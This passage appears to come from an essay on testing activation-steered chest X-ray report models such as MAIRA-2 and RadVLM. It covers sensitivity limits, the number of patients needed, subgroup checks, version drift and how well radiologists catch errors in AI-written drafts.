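The results should give sensitivity and specificity for each finding. Researchers need to decide beforehand how to score "possible pneumothorax" and a report that doesn't mention the pleura. They should also include dangerous findings that the steering doesn't target, because off-target changes were more common than on-target ones in MAIRA-2.

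The largest acceptable loss of sensitivity for each dangerous finding also has to be fixed before anyone sees the results. Suppose a hospital allows a loss of one percentage point for pneumothorax and tests 300 patients who have one. Steering recovers 12 pneumothoraces that the unsteered model missed, but loses 6 that it had reported:

change in sensitivity = (12 − 6) / 300 = +2 points

standard error = √(12 + 6 − 6²/300) / 300 = 1.4 points

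The 95% interval runs from −0.8 to +4.8 points, so the steered model passes. But in six patients' reports (2%), steering removed a correct finding that could be urgent. I think a hospital should set a separate limit on these new misses, because a net gain can hide them.

Small losses of specificity also add up. If a hospital takes 100,000 chest X-rays a year, 98,000 of them without a pneumothorax, and steering raises the model's false-positive rate from 0.5% to 1%, radiologists will have to reject 490 more false reports of pneumothorax a year.

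### How many patients are enough?

Suppose steering causes no new misses among n patients with a pneumothorax. If the true rate of new misses is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

With 300 patients, the true rate could still be about 1%. With 1,000, it could be 0.3%.

The 1% figure can make steering look safer than the test has shown, because steering can only lose findings that the model reported without steering. If the unsteered model had found 210 of the 300 pneumothoraces, the bound for those 210 would be 3/210, or 1.4%.

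Requiring zero new misses in 300 patients would also reject many acceptable models. If the true rate were 0.5%, half the limit, the chance of seeing none would be only 22%. A larger test can tolerate a few and still keep the upper bound at 1%:

| New misses in the test | Patients needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300 |
| 1 | 475 |
| 2 | 630 |
| 3 | 775 |

If 2% of a hospital's chest X-rays show a pneumothorax, finding 300 positive cases would take about 15,000 consecutive studies. Researchers could instead pick positive cases from the archive to measure sensitivity and use consecutive patients to measure specificity. They shouldn't find the positive cases only by searching old reports, since that would leave out every pneumothorax the original radiologist missed. Chest CT scans from the same day could help find some of the missed cases.

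Testing more findings also makes a good model more likely to fail at least one. If the model has a 90% chance of passing on each of five dangerous findings, and the results are independent, it has only a 59% chance of passing on all five. It would be better to test a short list of findings with enough patients than to test twenty with too few.

### Other patients and later versions

A model can pass overall and still fail in one group of patients. Deepnoid compared M4CXR's rate of incorrect diagnoses with radiologists' in a retrospective trial at several hospitals. Kim reports that M4CXR was non-inferior (no worse than the radiologists by more than a set margin) at every hospital, in every age group, and for outpatients, inpatients, emergency patients and people being screened. These are the right groups to check, but the announcement doesn't give the margin or the number of patients in each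 group.

If 300 pneumothoraces are split evenly among four settings, each has 75, and finding no new misses in 75 patients is still compatible with a true new-miss rate of 4%. For steering, I would add patients X-rayed lying down and patients with tubes or drains, because both can make a pneumothorax or effusion look different.

The FDA recommends test data from several sites, generally not the ones that supplied the training data. For a steered model, the test data should also exclude the patients whose records researchers used to find the features or choose the steering strength.

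Each model update requires repeating the test, and probably the search for features too, because suppress lists do not transfer between models. The test should compare the updated model with the original version. Otherwise, with a one-point limit, five successive updates could each lose 0.8 points against the previous version and pass, leaving the model 4 points worse than the original. To prevent this, the FDA recommends comparing each modified device with both the original and the most recent version. It also asks makers how users will see which version produced a result and whether there is a plan for returning to an earlier version. A hospital could let users identify the version by storing the steering strength with every draft.

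### Do radiologists catch errors in drafts?

Companies and hospitals rely on radiologists to correct the drafts, but the available studies mostly measure speed and average quality. At Northwestern, Huang and colleagues found that AI drafts were associated with 15.5% more efficient documentation and no change in radiologist-rated accuracy. This result is reassuring, particularly because it comes from real care, but it is an average over all the drafts. If most drafts were correct, the average would be weak evidence of whether radiologists corrected the rest.

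In a study in South Korea, AIRead drafts saved five radiologists an average of 14 seconds per image on 758 X-rays and raised their sensitivity for certain findings, according to AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model validated in chest x-ray study*. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, junior radiologists' reports scored 4.36 for quality with AI drafts and 4.12 without them. A senior radiologist corrected the reports before anyone used them for treatment, but many hospitals might not have this second check.

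Harrison.ai reports that its drafts contained, on average, 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed. This shows that a draft can help, but it doesn't measure how many findings a radiologist overlooks because the draft omits them. The company also reports a 49% cut in reporting time, some of which could come from checking the image less carefully.

A more direct test would be to plant known errors in drafts and count how many of those errors radiologists correct, but no such study seems to exist for report-writing models. The planted errors should be the kinds steering makes, such as an added effusion or a deleted pneumothorax, and the study should include enough correct drafts that the radiologists don't become unusually suspicious. The same radiologists should also read similar images without drafts for comparison.

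The result could decide whether steering is worth using. On the main test set, steering RadVLM removed 654 missing findings and added 1,112 false ones. The table shows how many would remain in the final reports under two invented assumptions about radiologists:

| Errors that radiologists correct | Change in missing findings | Change in false findings |
|---|---|---|
| 70% of both kinds | −196 | +334 |
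| 50% of missing findings and 90% of false ones | −327 | +111 |

The second assumption seems more realistic to me. A radiologist reading a false finding has a specific claim to check, but to notice an omission they have to find the abnormality without help. If so, steering that makes drafts more complete could improve the final reports even though the drafts contain more errors.

More complete drafts could also make radiologists less careful. Suppose steering cuts the number of pneumothoraces the drafts miss from 100 to 80, but radiologists trust the drafts more and catch 45% of the omissions instead of 60%. The final reports would then miss 44 instead of 40. Researchers should therefore measure the share of omissions that radiologists catch separately for steered and unsteered drafts.

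### Starting with low-risk uses

Removing invented notes of phone calls looks like a safe first use, because it removes no diagnosis. The model drafts the report before any call takes place, so a draft that describes one is almost certainly wrong, and the note could lead staff to believe that someone has already warned the treating doctor.

Steering may not be safe. Steering MAIRA-2's telephone feature almost never affected mentions of phone calls, but it changed unrelated content in more than half of reports. An ordinary program could find and delete sentences that mention phone calls, and the hospital could verify that every other word stayed the same. Steering would have to offer some advantage over that program to justify the extra testing.

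Invented comparisons are harder to delete because they often share a sentence with a real finding. For example, "unchanged small effusion" should become "small effusion". Steering might handle this better than deletion, but the test would have to confirm that the report still mentions the effusion and still calls it small. One of Li and colleagues' steered reports lost its mention of pulmonary edema.

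Steering meant to change diagnoses needs the full test, including the planted errors. I would be most cautious about edits that remove findings, because the draft may contain nothing to prompt the radiologist to look again.

The hospital can also limit where it uses the drafts. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Drafting of Chest X-Ray Reports*, a position statement from the Korean Society of Thoracic Radiology, draws on a review of 60 cases by 20 specialists using an unsteered drafting tool. The blogger jryoungw reports in *AI 기반 판독문 생성* that the specialists reached a favourable consensus only for health screening. They judged the tool reliable for that use, and considered it appropriate in hospitals with radiologists if a radiologist validated every report. They reached no such agreement for emergency or intensive care, where a missed pneumothorax is more likely to be urgent.
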